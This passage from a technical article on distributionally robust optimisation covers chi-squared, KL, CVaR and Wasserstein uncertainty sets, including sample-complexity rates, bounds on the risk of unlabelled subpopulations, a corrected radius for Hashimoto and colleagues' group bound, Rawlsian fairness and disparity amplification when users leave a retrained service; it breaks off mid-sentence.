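So far the comparison has taken the data distribution $P$ as known. In practice we have $N$ examples from it, and the model that minimises the robust risk on them may not minimise the true robust risk. For losses between 0 and $M$, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the excess robust risk falls at a rate of

$$N^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in $N$ over all such problems. Every order from 2 upwards therefore has the usual $1/\sqrt N$ rate, and every lower order has a slower one. Since lower orders admit more shifts, the chi-squared ball is the most permissive in the family that keeps the usual rate.

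The cause of the slowdown is rare high losses. Suppose that the loss is 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The worst case raises the probability of a high loss from $p$ to roughly a constant times $p^{1/k_*}$. If $p=1/N$, a sample of $N$ examples has about a 37% chance of containing no high loss at all, and the estimated robust risk is then 0. The estimate therefore misses an amount of order $N^{-1/k_*}$, which is larger than the ordinary sampling error of $1/\sqrt N$ when $k$ is below 2. The last column of this table gives the true robust risk for $p=0.001$, with balls of the same size as before:

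| Order $k$ | $k_*$ | Rate | Data needed to halve the error | Robust risk at $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ (CVaR) | 1 | $N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much | 0.005 |
| 4 | 1.33 | $N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much | 0.019 |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 2 | $N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much | 0.064 |
| 1.5 | 3 | $N^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much | 0.126 |
| 1 (KL) | $\infty$ | slower than any power of $N$ | grows with $N$ | 0.324 |

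With a KL ball, the robust risk in this example falls only like $1/\log(1/p)$ as $p$ shrinks, so a type of data point too rare to appear in the sample can still account for much of that risk.

The constants depend on the radius. For a single fixed model and the chi-squared ball, Duchi and Namkoong's upper bound on the estimation error is, with probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$,

$$\frac{10\,M\,(1+r)}{\sqrt N}\,\max\Big(\frac{c}{c-1},\,2\Big)\Big(\frac12+\sqrt{t+2\log N}\Big),\qquad c=\sqrt{1+r}.$$

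For $r \ge 3$, the upper bound grows in proportion to $1+r$, while the lower bound grows only as $\sqrt r$. The data needed for a given precision therefore grow at least in proportion to the radius $r$ and at most roughly with its square. The upper bound also grows without limit as $r$ approaches 0, but this must be an artefact of the proof, because the robust risk then becomes an ordinary average.

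These results help compare divergences, but they are not useful for deciding how large a dataset should be. At $r=4$ and 95% confidence, it takes about 350,000 examples for the upper bound to fall below $M$, the largest possible error. When training chooses among models with $d$ parameters, the bound grows by a further factor of about $\sqrt d$, and Duchi and Namkoong leave open whether a smaller factor is possible.

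The slow rates for low orders are worst-case rates. Duchi and Namkoong show that, for a fixed data distribution, the learned parameters approach their limit at the usual $1/\sqrt N$ rate for any order above 1. This requires a smooth dual with a unique minimum and, for the chi-squared ball, losses with a finite fourth moment. Under these conditions the parameters are also approximately normally distributed, so a developer can compute confidence intervals for them.

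Newer work fills in parts of the theory. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with $\phi$-divergences* (2026) uses a single method to derive matching upper and lower bounds for CVaR, KL, the chi-squared divergence and the wider Cressie–Read family, where earlier papers treated each case separately. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026) studies classifiers when the loss counts errors. In that setting, Duchi and Namkoong's argument does not cover all standard classes of classifiers, and earlier upper and lower bounds for the chi-squared ball did not match.

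### The case for CVaR

CVaR exactly fits the aim of protecting every group with a share of at least $\alpha$. A distribution $Q$ belongs to the CVaR set if and only if it describes a subpopulation of at least that size, meaning that the data distribution is a mixture $P=\beta Q+(1-\beta)Q'$ with $\beta\ge\alpha$. This is because the remainder $(P-\alpha Q)/(1-\alpha)$ is a valid distribution exactly when no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$.

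The chi-squared ball of radius $1/\alpha-1$ contains all of these subpopulations and other distributions, so its robust risk is never lower than CVaR. Both are upper bounds on the group's risk, and CVaR is the tighter one. In the ten-loss example the difference is small, with CVaR at 4.50 and the chi-squared risk at 4.58. For the loss that is 1 with probability 0.001, the chi-squared risk is nearly 13 times CVaR.

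CVaR also takes less computation to optimize than the constrained chi-squared form. Levy and colleagues give a method for CVaR that needs about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ gradients, which matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Their best method for the constrained chi-squared form needs about $r/\varepsilon^3$.

### What the chi-squared ball offers instead

Some of the extra distributions in the chi-squared ball are useful. With $\alpha=0.2$, CVaR can raise the share of a group with 0.1% of the data to at most 0.5%, while the chi-squared ball can raise it to 6.4%. A developer who uses the chi-squared ball and sets $\alpha$ too high therefore still gives smaller groups some extra weight.

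The Kusuoka representation, a general result on risk measures, implies that the chi-squared robust risk is the highest value among certain mixtures of CVaRs at different levels. For the ten losses at $r=4$, the mixture with the highest value puts 29% of its weight on level 0.1, 58% on level 0.2 and 13% on level 0.3. The chi-squared robust risk therefore accounts for a range of group sizes, while CVaR requires a single one.

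Graded weights also make training steadier. In the ten-loss example, suppose the loss of the minority example that started at 3 has grown to 3.9 and then rises to 4.1, while the other losses stay the same. CVaR at level 0.2 changes its weight from 0 to 5, because it overtakes the majority example with a loss of 4. In the chi-squared ball with $r=4$, its weight rises from 1.44 to 1.94. When two losses tie at the CVaR threshold, the worst-case weights are not unique, so the gradient may not exist. The chi-squared weights are unique except in the special cases noted earlier.

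The chi-squared worst case also often uses more of the data. CVaR with $\alpha=0.5$ gives zero weight to half of the examples, while the chi-squared ball with $r=1$ gives zero weight only to the three with zero loss.

The penalised chi-squared form is smooth, but this is a smaller advantage because CVaR can be smoothed too. Levy and colleagues do this by adding a KL penalty while keeping the cap of $1/\alpha$ on the weights.

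Hashimoto and colleagues say they chose the chi-squared ball because it is straightforward to optimise and did better in their trials than balls based on other $f$-divergences. The second reason would be more persuasive, but they mention it only in passing and give no figures.

### Balls that move the data

The sets so far only change the probabilities of the training examples. A Wasserstein ball also lets the examples themselves change. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The worst case can therefore include inputs that are absent from the training data, such as slightly altered images or an unrecorded accent, if they are close to training examples under the chosen distance between inputs.

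The Wasserstein distance between the whole data distribution and that of one group with share $\alpha$ is $1-\alpha$ times the distance between the group and everyone else, because only the examples outside the group have to move. For small groups, this factor is close to 1 whether the share is 5% or 0.5%, so the distance depends mainly on how much the group's examples differ from the rest. A developer who knows only a minimum group share can therefore calculate a chi-squared radius from it, but not a Wasserstein radius.

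The worst case over a Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$ is at most

$$E_P[\ell]+\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell),$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$ is the steepest rate at which the loss changes as the input moves. Kuhn and colleagues report that the bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear models. In those cases, robust training is average-loss training plus a penalty on the size of the parameters. The penalty does not depend on who has the high losses, so each group still pulls on the parameters in proportion to its share. This kind of robustness can help with noisy or altered inputs, but it does not make up for a group's small numbers.

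In 2018, Duchi and Namkoong described Wasserstein problems as hard to solve and tractable only in restrictive cases. The methods have since improved. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues lists stochastic gradient methods, a Python library, and specialised algorithms for logistic regression that are several orders of magnitude faster than general solvers. One approach for neural networks keeps the required robustness small enough that the search over altered inputs has a single peak.

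### Choosing an order in practice

Researchers have not settled on one set for all purposes. For confidence bounds on an average, Kuhn and colleagues cite results favouring the likelihood ball (the Cressie–Read limit as $k$ approaches 0), which gives the least conservative bound in large samples when its radius shrinks as $1/N$. They also say the statistical properties of distributionally robust optimisation are underexplored. For fixed radii, Duchi and Namkoong consider the lack of guidance on choosing a set the most important limitation of their work, and they doubt that users can be expected to justify a particular divergence.

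Their own simulations show the trade-off. They trained linear classifiers on 100 examples with five features and tested them on data in which the true decision boundary had rotated. Average-loss training had the lowest mean loss without rotation, order 1.5 had the lowest under large rotations, and the ranking of the methods reversed in between. All the balls had $\rho=0.5$, which at orders 1.5, 2 and 4 corresponds to a smallest protected share of 0.53, 0.50 and 0.52. The balls were similar in size by this measure, so the differences in loss come mainly from the order.

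Duchi and Namkoong suggest choosing the order of the divergence and the radius together by validation. One method sorts the training data by outcome into five equal groups, holds out a fifth of each and picks the model with the lowest loss on its worst held-out group. The other uses a small extra dataset from a group known to do worse than average. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, 100 extra examples from a moderately rare group were enough to select a model that also did well on a much rarer group, with little loss in average performance.

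## Why does the objective protect groups that nobody has labelled?

The robust risk bounds a group's risk once the ball is large enough to contain the group's distribution. The required size depends only on the group's share of the population. A developer therefore needs to know how small the groups might be, but not who belongs to them or what their members have in common.

### From a group's share to a radius

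Take a group with share $\alpha$ and distribution $P_k$, and let $\pi_k(z)$ be the probability that an example $z$ comes from that group. By Bayes' rule, the group's weight on the example is

$$L_k(z)=\frac{dP_k}{dP}(z)=\frac{\pi_k(z)}{\alpha}.$$

A probability is never above 1, so the weight lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$. In the mean square of the weights, we can replace one of the two factors by this cap:

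$$E_P[L_k^2]\le\frac1\alpha\,E_P[L_k]=\frac1\alpha.$$

The chi-squared divergence is the mean square minus 1, so $D(P_k\,\|\,P)\le 1/\alpha-1$. The ball of that radius contains the group's distribution, and therefore

$$R_k(\theta)\le R_{\mathrm{rob}}\big(\theta;\tfrac1\alpha-1\big)=\min_\eta\Big\{\frac{1}{\sqrt\alpha}\sqrt{E_P\big[(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta)_+^2\big]}+\eta\Big\}.$$

The dual's multiplier $\sqrt{1+r}$ has become $1/\sqrt\alpha$.

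The radius required to cover a group shrinks as the group grows, so one ball covers every group with a share of $\alpha$ or more. A group can be any part of the population, such as the speakers of one accent, people over 70, or a combination that nobody has thought to measure. The bound holds for every model, including the one training returns. If a model's robust risk at $r=4$ is 0.3, no group with a fifth or more of the data has an expected loss above 0.3.

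A smaller radius would not be large enough for all groups. If the group can be identified from every example, its weight is $1/\alpha$ on its own examples and 0 elsewhere, and its divergence is exactly $1/\alpha-1$. Suppose a minority with a share of 0.2 has a loss of 6 on every example, and everyone else has a loss of 1. The robust risk is 5.46 at $r=3$, which is less than the minority's risk, and exactly 6 at $r=4$.

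The harder a group is to distinguish from the rest of the data, the closer its distribution is to that of the whole population. If $\pi_k$ is 0.5 on 40% of the data and 0 on the rest, the group's share is still 0.2 but its divergence is only 1.5. If membership is independent of the examples, the divergence is 0 and the group's risk equals the average risk.

Other divergences have similar bounds. A convex function $f$ on the interval from 0 to $1/\alpha$ lies below the straight line between its endpoints, and averaging that line over the weights gives

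$$E_P[f(L_k)]\le(1-\alpha)f(0)+\alpha f(1/\alpha).$$

For the chi-squared and KL divergences, this gives the two radii compared earlier, $1/\alpha-1$ and $\log(1/\alpha)$. Duchi and Namkoong say it is challenging to connect the size of a subpopulation precisely to a divergence ball. The inequality makes this connection in one direction by showing how large a ball must be to contain every subpopulation of a given size.

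### The radius in the original paper

Hashimoto and colleagues introduced the group bound with a larger radius, $(1/\alpha-1)^2$. Their proof bounds the squared deviation $(L_k-1)^2$ by $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ at every example and then averages. This makes the radius larger than necessary, because weights that average 1 can reach $1/\alpha$ on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. When each example's group can be determined from the example itself, the squared deviation is only 1 outside group $k$.

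The step also fails for a group with more than half of the data, because a weight of 0 deviates from 1 by more than $1/\alpha-1$. With disjoint groups and a share of 0.8, the divergence is 0.25, but the paper's radius is 0.0625. If the loss is 1 for this group and 0 for everyone else, the robust risk at the paper's radius is 0.9, which is below the group's risk of 1. The error is harmless when the groups divide up the population, because developers set the radius from the smallest group, whose share is never above one half.

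*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same step for groups that may overlap. If two overlapping groups each had 80% of the data, even the smallest share would be too large for the proof. This problem does not arise in the paper's experiment on criminal reoffending, because the groups come in complementary pairs, such as men and women, so one group in each pair has at most half of the data.

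The following table compares the two radii. It also includes the multiplier from the paper's own dual formula, $\sqrt{2(1/\alpha-1)^2+1}$, which mixes the two conventions.

| Group share $\alpha$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient radius, $1/\alpha-1$ | 1.5 | 4 | 9 |
| Its multiplier, $1/\sqrt\alpha$ | 1.58 | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| Original radius, $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ | 2.25 | 16 | 81 |
| Its multiplier, $\sqrt{1+r}$ | 1.80 | 4.12 | 9.06 |
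| Printed multiplier | 2.35 | 5.74 | 12.77 |
| Smallest share that the original radius covers | 0.31 | 0.059 | 0.012 |

The original radius is too large by a factor of $1/\alpha-1$, which matters most for small groups. For groups that make up a tenth of the data, the radius is nine times as large as needed, and the ball includes distributions that put all their weight on the worst 1.2% of examples. By the estimates given earlier, using this larger radius takes roughly 9 to 81 times as much data for the same precision, and about nine times as many gradients with the best method for the constrained form. The larger radius does give some protection to groups smaller than a tenth, but a developer who wants that can deliberately choose a smaller $\alpha$.

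Levy and colleagues give the sharper calculation in an appendix. They use the same replacement of one factor with its cap to show that any distribution with weights of at most $1/\alpha$ has a divergence of at most $1/\alpha-1$. This calculation omits the factor of $1/2$ that appears in their general definition. They needed the result to analyse a smoothed version of CVaR, and they do not state it as a bound for demographic groups.

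Several later fairness papers kept the original radius, including *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) and *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). Zhai and colleagues also kept it, although their multiplier, $\sqrt{1+(1/\alpha-1)^2}$, is consistent with it. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) extends the pointwise argument to other $f$-divergences, which gives a radius of $f(1/\alpha)$. For the KL divergence and a share of 0.2, that radius is about 4.05, while the straight-line bound gives 1.61.

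### Where the slack comes from

The group bound also has a direct proof from the dual form, which shows what makes it loose. Write $E_k$ for the average within the group. For any threshold $\eta$,

$$R_k\le\eta+E_k[(\ell-\eta)_+]\le\eta+\sqrt{E_k[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}\le\eta+\sqrt{\frac{E_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}{\alpha}}.$$

The first inequality replaces group members' losses below $\eta$ with $\eta$. The second replaces the mean excess with the root mean square, which is higher if members' losses differ. The third adds the excess losses of people outside the group.

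If the group has a share of exactly $\alpha$ and does not overlap with the others, the bound is exact only when all its members have the same loss and nobody outside it has a higher one. The example with losses of 6 and 1 meets this condition. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that, when losses are equal within each group, the threshold picks out the group with the highest risk. Robust training then does the same as group DRO without the labels.

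In the ten-loss example, the minority's losses are 3 and 5, and its risk is 4. At $r=4$ the threshold is 2.845, and the chain of inequalities works out as follows:

| Quantity | Value | Reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Minority's risk | 4 | |
| After the first inequality | 4 | No minority loss is below the threshold |
| After the second | 4.373 | The minority's two losses differ |
| After the third (robust risk) | 4.577 | One majority example has a loss of 4 |

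About two thirds of the slack comes from the spread within the minority. CVaR at level 0.2 is 4.5, which lies between the minority's risk and the robust risk. Zhai et al. and *Alpha and Prejudice* both prove this ordering for the original radius. That radius is 16 here, and it raises the bound on the minority's risk to 5, the largest loss in the data.

Slack can change the model that training selects. Suppose one model gives everyone a loss of 2, while another gives one person in five a loss of 5 and everyone else 0, with the same proportions in every labelled group. Every labelled group then has a risk of 2 under the first model and 1 under the second. At $r=4$, however, the second model's robust risk is 5, against 2 for the first, so robust training selects the first. This choice protects the fifth of people with high losses in case they are themselves a group. A developer who cares only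 about the labelled groups ends up with twice the risk in each of them, in exchange for protection they did not want.

### A low-loss group with a bad tail

According to Hashimoto and colleagues, their approach does worst when a group has a low average loss but a small fraction of its losses are very high. If that fraction makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, the worst-case distribution can concentrate on it rather than on another group whose average loss is higher.

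Suppose that a minority with a tenth of the data has a loss of 2 on every example. A ninth of the majority, also a tenth of the data, has a loss of 5, and the rest of the majority has a loss of 0. The majority's risk is about 0.56, far below the minority's. The worst-case weights nevertheless favour the majority's tail:

| Part of the data | Share | Loss | Weight at $r=4$ | Weight at $r=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
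| Minority | 0.1 | 2 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Majority, high losses | 0.1 | 5 | 6.54 | 10 |
| Majority, the rest | 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The radius of 9 guarantees a bound for groups with a tenth of the data. At that radius the minority has no influence on the gradient, whereas average-loss training would give its examples a weight of 1. Improving predictions for the minority would not lower the objective until the majority's high losses had fallen to 2. At $r=4$, which guarantees a bound only for groups with a fifth of the data or more, the minority's examples have a weight of 2.67.

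The guarantee still holds at $r=9$, since the minority's risk of 2 is below the robust risk of 5. But an upper bound on a group's risk does not imply extra weight for that group, and enlarging the ball to secure the bound can reduce the group's weight. Whether this is a fault depends on the people in the tail, who are also a tenth of the population and whom the model serves worse than it serves the minority.

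### Hidden groups in a mixture

The bound alone does not show what the trained model will look like. For example, Hashimoto and colleagues estimate a single median for a majority group around $-1$ and a minority group, with a tenth of the data, around 1. Average-loss training returns about $-1$, the centre of the majority. The fair estimate is 0, which is equally far from both groups, and the robust estimate is close to it. At the robust estimate, the majority's losses are low and similar, so the worst-case distribution drops many majority points and gives much of its weight to the minority.

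Duchi and Namkoong prove a more general result for CVaR, which they chose because the calculations for other divergences are similar but tedious. In their first example, each person belongs to one of several hidden groups. Group $v$ makes up a share $p_v$ of the population, and each member's value is a centre $\theta_v$ plus Gaussian noise of the same size in every group. The task is to find one estimate $\theta$ for everyone, where the loss is half the squared distance between $\theta$ and a person's value.

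Average-loss training gives the weighted mean of the centres, $\sum_v p_v\theta_v$. Someone who knew the groups could instead minimise the highest group risk, which would give the Chebyshev centre, the middle of the smallest ball that contains all the $\theta_v$. Duchi and Namkoong show that the CVaR estimate, which uses no group labels, approaches the same point as the level $\alpha$ falls to 0.

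At a low level, CVaR depends only on people very far from the estimate. Because the noise is Gaussian, such extreme distances become rare so quickly that a group whose centre is slightly farther away contains nearly all of these people, however small its share of the population. The estimate therefore has to move towards that group until the farthest centres are equally far away.

The convergence can be slow. Take one dimension, with 90% of people centred on 0, 10% centred on 4, and noise with a variance of 1. Solving for the CVaR estimate numerically gives these results:

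| CVaR level | Estimate | Majority's mean squared error | Minority's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average loss) | 0.40 | 1.2 | 14.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 2.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.56 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Limit at 0 | 2.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Setting the level to the minority's true share moves the estimate only about halfway from the average to the minimax solution, because people at the edge of the majority also have high losses and pull the estimate back.

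The limit depends on the groups having equal noise. If one group has centre 0 and variance 1, and another has centre 3 and variance 4, the minimax estimate is 2, which gives both groups a mean squared error of 5. But the second group has the heavier tail wherever the estimate is, so the CVaR estimate tends to 3 as robustness becomes extreme. There the second group's error falls to 4, while the first group's rises to 10.

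Duchi and Namkoong's second example is linear regression, where the noise can differ between groups. Each group has its own coefficients and Gaussian features with mean zero, so its prediction errors are also Gaussian with mean zero. The group's risk is half the variance of those errors, so the group with the highest risk also has the heaviest tail, and CVaR training again tends to the minimax solution.

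### Choosing the radius

A developer who can specify the smallest group share worth protecting, $\alpha$, should set $r=1/\alpha-1$. The bound also limits a group's mean loss on the training data, but there the relevant share is the group's share of the sample, which varies by chance. In about one in eight samples of 200 examples, a group with 5% of the population makes up 3% or less of the sample. With little data, $\alpha$ should therefore be lower than the population share suggests. For the guarantee to carry over to new data, the robust risk must also be well estimated.

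The formula gives the radius at which the bound holds for every possible model, but training may reach a fair model at a smaller one. With two disjoint groups, raising the minority's share from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ uses a divergence of

$$\frac{(\beta-\alpha)^2}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

Equalising the two risks required a minority share of one half in the earlier example of a single prediction for people with true values of 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.2$, this takes a radius of 0.5625, well below the 4 needed for the guarantee. A developer with a small labelled validation set can search for such a radius, which may avoid giving too much weight to the tail.

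If the developer overestimates the smallest share, the guarantee weakens gradually. Let $\eta^*$ be the best threshold at the radius for $\alpha$. By the direct proof, the risk $R_\beta$ of a group with a smaller share $\beta$ satisfies

$$R_\beta\le\eta^*+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\beta}}\,\big(R_{\mathrm{rob}}-\eta^*\big).$$

If a group is a quarter of the planned size, the allowance above the threshold doubles. The corresponding bound for CVaR uses the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ without the square root, so its allowance quadruples. A small group also gets some indirect protection from being part of a larger one. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that if the small group's share and another group's add up to at least $\alpha$, the bound covers the two combined. This limits their average risk as a combined group, but the smaller group's own risk may still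 be higher.

Sometimes nobody can give even a rough lower limit on the groups' shares. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) suggests choosing the highest acceptable loss instead, then finding $\alpha^*$, the smallest subpopulation size for which a model is guaranteed to stay within that limit. For the ten losses and an acceptable loss of 4, $\alpha^*$ is 0.3, because the three highest losses average 4. The chi-squared bound is slightly more conservative. It reaches 4 at $r=2$, so it guarantees the limit only for groups that make up at least a third of the data.

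The paper's estimator first predicts the loss from a chosen set of attributes and then uses those predictions to search for the worst subpopulation. This averages out some of the variation between people with the same attributes, which is one source of slack in the group bound. The theory guarantees that the estimated size is close to $\alpha^*$ unless $\alpha^*$ is below a minimum set in advance. The error bound grows as that minimum approaches 0, and the paper conjectures that this is unavoidable because very small subpopulations provide little data.

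## What kind of fairness is this, and does it last when a model is retrained on its users?

Hashimoto and colleagues take their idea of fairness from the political philosopher John Rawls. They treat accurate prediction as a good that a developer distributes among people, and judge the distribution by Rawls's difference principle, which calls for the greatest possible welfare for the worst-off group. Rawls also argued that such an arrangement is stable, because minorities have reason to consent to it and keep it going. Stability matters for a service that retrains its model on data from its users, because if people leave when the model serves them badly, the next model has less data from people like them.

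### The worst-off group or equality?

Many fairness criteria require equality between groups. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ones. Demographic parity requires a classifier's predictions to be independent of group membership. Equalised odds requires this only among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction, equalised odds means every group has the same true positive rate (the share of actual positives that the classifier finds) and the same false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that it wrongly marks as positive).

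A small example shows how far these aims can differ. Suppose that half of each group are actual positives, and that a developer can choose among three classifiers:

| Classifier | Majority: true / false positive rate | Minority: true / false positive rate | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% / 5% | 85% / 15% | 5% | 15% |
| B | 84% / 16% | 84% / 16% | 16% | 16% |
| C | 80% / 0% | 100% / 20% | 10% | 10% |

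Only B satisfies equalised odds, but it has the highest worst-group error of the three. C has the lowest, and its error rate is the same in both groups, but all its errors in the majority are missed positives and all its errors in the minority are false alarms. If the model predicts who will commit a crime, everyone C wrongly flags is in the minority. A loss that counts all errors alike doesn't measure this difference between the groups.

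A developer can also achieve equality by making some people worse off. With classifier A, flipping a random ninth of the majority's predictions would raise the majority's error to 15% and satisfy equalised odds without helping anyone in the minority. Lees, Balashankar and Subramanian (2019), in *Pareto-Efficient Fairness for Skewed Subgroup Data*, warn that equality constraints can have this effect when outcomes are very unevenly distributed across groups.

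Minimising the highest group risk allows this, since the worst-group error is 15% before and after the flip. Adding a second condition, Pareto efficiency, rules it out by requiring that no available model is better for one group and at least as good for all the others. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) combines the two conditions for labelled groups.

### A chi-squared ball that penalises gaps

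The chi-squared divergence can also be used to pursue equality, as in Jung and colleagues' FairDRO, which needs group labels during training but not afterwards. Among the people with each true outcome, the method starts with equal weight on each group and lets the group weights vary within a chi-squared ball. It then averages the results across outcomes.

Unlike in the robust risk, the weights may be negative. The standard-deviation formula then holds at every radius, so the objective for one outcome is

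$$\text{mean of the group risks}+\sqrt r\times\text{their standard deviation}.$$

The objective is $0.10+0.05\sqrt r$ for classifier A, which has errors of 5% and 15%. For the version with flipped predictions it is 0.15, which is lower when $r$ exceeds 1. This happens because each of the two groups starts with a weight of $1/2$, and the worst case changes the better-served group's weight to $(1-\sqrt r)/2$. That weight is negative when $r$ exceeds 1, so raising the group's error lowers the objective.

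Jung and colleagues tested FairDRO on income prediction, criminal reoffending, face images and online comments. It generally gave the best trade-off between accuracy and the gap between groups, although one rival method was more accurate on the face images. On the reoffending data, the weight of the better-served group was briefly negative early in training, then settled. The accuracy gap plotted for that data became negligible on test data too.

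### Harm below the threshold

Without group labels, a developer cannot check Pareto efficiency group by group. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021) object in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* that robust training may do "unnecessary harm" to people whose losses are below the threshold. In the ten-loss example, the threshold at $r=4$ is 2.845, so the seven lowest losses could all rise to 2.8 without changing the robust risk of 4.577, even though the average loss would rise from 1.7 to 3.16.

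The proposed remedy gives every example a small minimum weight, as well as the usual maximum of $1/\alpha$. The resulting objective is close to CVaR at level $\alpha$, except that every example counts. If two models serve the worst-off equally well, the objective is lower for the one that serves everyone else better.

Martinez and colleagues also found a limit to how small a group any such method can usefully protect. If the best possible prediction of a yes-or-no outcome is right 90% of the time for every kind of person, then 10% of people have outcomes that differ from the prediction. Matching each of them with a similar person whose outcome agrees with the prediction gives a group, one fifth of the population, in which both outcomes are equally likely for every kind of person. A classifier that must protect every possible group of that size can do no better than give everyone a probability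 of one half.

They show that, in general, this happens at or below a critical group share equal to the number of classes times the average probability of the least likely class. Their result covers cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and the Brier score, a squared error on probabilities. The problem arises sooner with the chi-squared ball. In this example, the coin-toss distribution has a divergence of 1.78, so the useless classifier is optimal at that radius, well below the $r=4$ that guarantees protection for every group with a fifth of the data.

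On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the critical share is about 0.3. With a planned share of 0.15, the method of Hashimoto and colleagues was right for 55% to 57% of people in each of four ethnic groups, and Blind Pareto Fairness for 62% to 68%. Predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate in all four groups. With a planned share of 0.4, both methods reached the same accuracies, between 79% and 88%. The minimum weight therefore helped most where protecting hypothetical groups had greatly reduced accuracy for the actual groups.

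### Limits that the original authors set

Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it gives weight to in the worst case may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. For example, a lending model might have its highest losses on people with irregular incomes from every background, while its predictions are moderately worse across one ethnic group. Hashimoto and colleagues also regard fairness as a causal question, which a method based only on observed losses can only partly address.

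They acknowledge that their argument inherits objections to Rawls. J. J. Altham objected in 1973 to Rawls's focus on an abstract worst-off group rather than on demographic groups or individuals. His objection applies directly to a worst-case distribution, which may not match any recognisable group. Dennis Mueller and colleagues criticised Rawls's extreme aversion to risk in 1974. The radius softens this objection because developers can use it to choose a point between the average loss and the largest loss.

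In 1975, John Harsanyi defended the alternative of maximising total welfare while counting a gain for less when it goes to someone who is already well off. When Hashimoto and colleagues fix the threshold $\eta$, their robust training method minimises $E_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]$. This has the form of Harsanyi's rule, because it is an average over individuals in which reducing a high loss counts for more than reducing a low one. Hashimoto and colleagues do not take a side in the philosophical debate.

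### Users who leave

The other half of Rawls's argument, stability, becomes a question about how the user population changes. Hashimoto and colleagues use the term disparity amplification for a feedback loop in which a badly served group shrinks, counts for less in the next round of training and is then served even worse. In their model, group $k$ is expected to have $n_k^{(t)}$ users in round $t$. A fraction $\nu(R_k)$ of them stay, where $\nu$ falls as the group's risk rises, and $b_k$ new users arrive:

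$$n_k^{(t+1)} = n_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k,\qquad \alpha_k^{(t+1)}=\frac{n_k^{(t+1)}}{\sum_j n_j^{(t+1)}}.$$

The developer then trains the next model on the new mix of users. If a group's retention rate $\nu$ stays constant, its size settles at $b_k/(1-\nu)$. With $b_k = 100$ newcomers per round, a group that keeps 90% of its users settles at 1,000, and one that keeps 70% settles at about 333. A modest difference in retention can thus make one group three times as large as another with the same number of newcomers.

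A state in which the numbers no longer change is a fixed point. It is fair if all groups have the same risk, but it may still be unstable, so that a small random imbalance grows. Hashimoto and colleagues give a condition for this when all $K$ groups have the same number of users and the same risk $R$. With average-loss training and a strongly convex loss, the fixed point is unstable if

$$\text{largest eigenvalue of } G H^{-1} G^\top \;>\; \frac{K\,(1-\nu(R))}{-\nu'(R)}.$$

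Each row of $G$ is the gradient of one group's risk, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average risk. The left side measures how much the groups' risks change when their shares shift. The right side is low when retention is both high and sensitive to risk.

Their example is estimating a mean. One group has the value $-1$, the other has the value 1, the loss is $(\theta-z)^2$, and retention is $\nu(R)=e^{-R}$. The fair estimate is 0, where both groups have a risk of 1. The gradients there are 2 and $-2$ and the second derivative is 2, so the left side is $(4+4)/2=4$. The right side is $2(e-1)\approx3.4$, so the fair estimate is unstable.

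Under the update rule, a small imbalance between the groups grows by about 10% per round, because the estimate moves towards the larger group and more of that group's members stay. Eventually the model serves the majority almost perfectly and retains nearly all of them, so the majority keeps growing. The minority's loss approaches 4 and its retention falls to about 2%, which leaves little more than each round's newcomers, so its share of the data tends to zero.

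Faster departures can sometimes help. With $\nu(R)=e^{-2R}$, the right side of the condition rises to about 6.4, so the fair estimate is stable. Only 14% of users then stay from one round to the next, and most of the data comes from newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from both groups. With absolute instead of squared loss, no retention function can make average-loss training stable, because the estimate is the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups differ in size.

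Equality constraints do not necessarily stop the feedback loop. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and Khalili (2019) found that representation can worsen even under commonly used fairness criteria, until some groups disappear from the data. They conclude that developers should consider how users are likely to react when choosing a criterion.

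### When robust training keeps a group from shrinking

In the mean-estimation example, robust training reverses the drift. At $r=4$ the ball contains an equal mix of the two groups as long as the smaller one has at least 5.3% of the users, and the robust estimate is then exactly 0. Each round, both groups keep 37% of their users, and any difference in their sizes shrinks by 63%.

For the general case, Hashimoto and colleagues give a condition that keeps a group's share above a chosen floor $\alpha_{\min}$. Let $b$ be the total number of newcomers per round, and suppose that no group's retention exceeds $\nu_{\max}$. The group must start above the floor, its share of newcomers must be above the floor too, and the total number of users must be at most $b/(1-\nu_{\max})$. The group's share then stays above $\alpha_{\min}$ in the next round if

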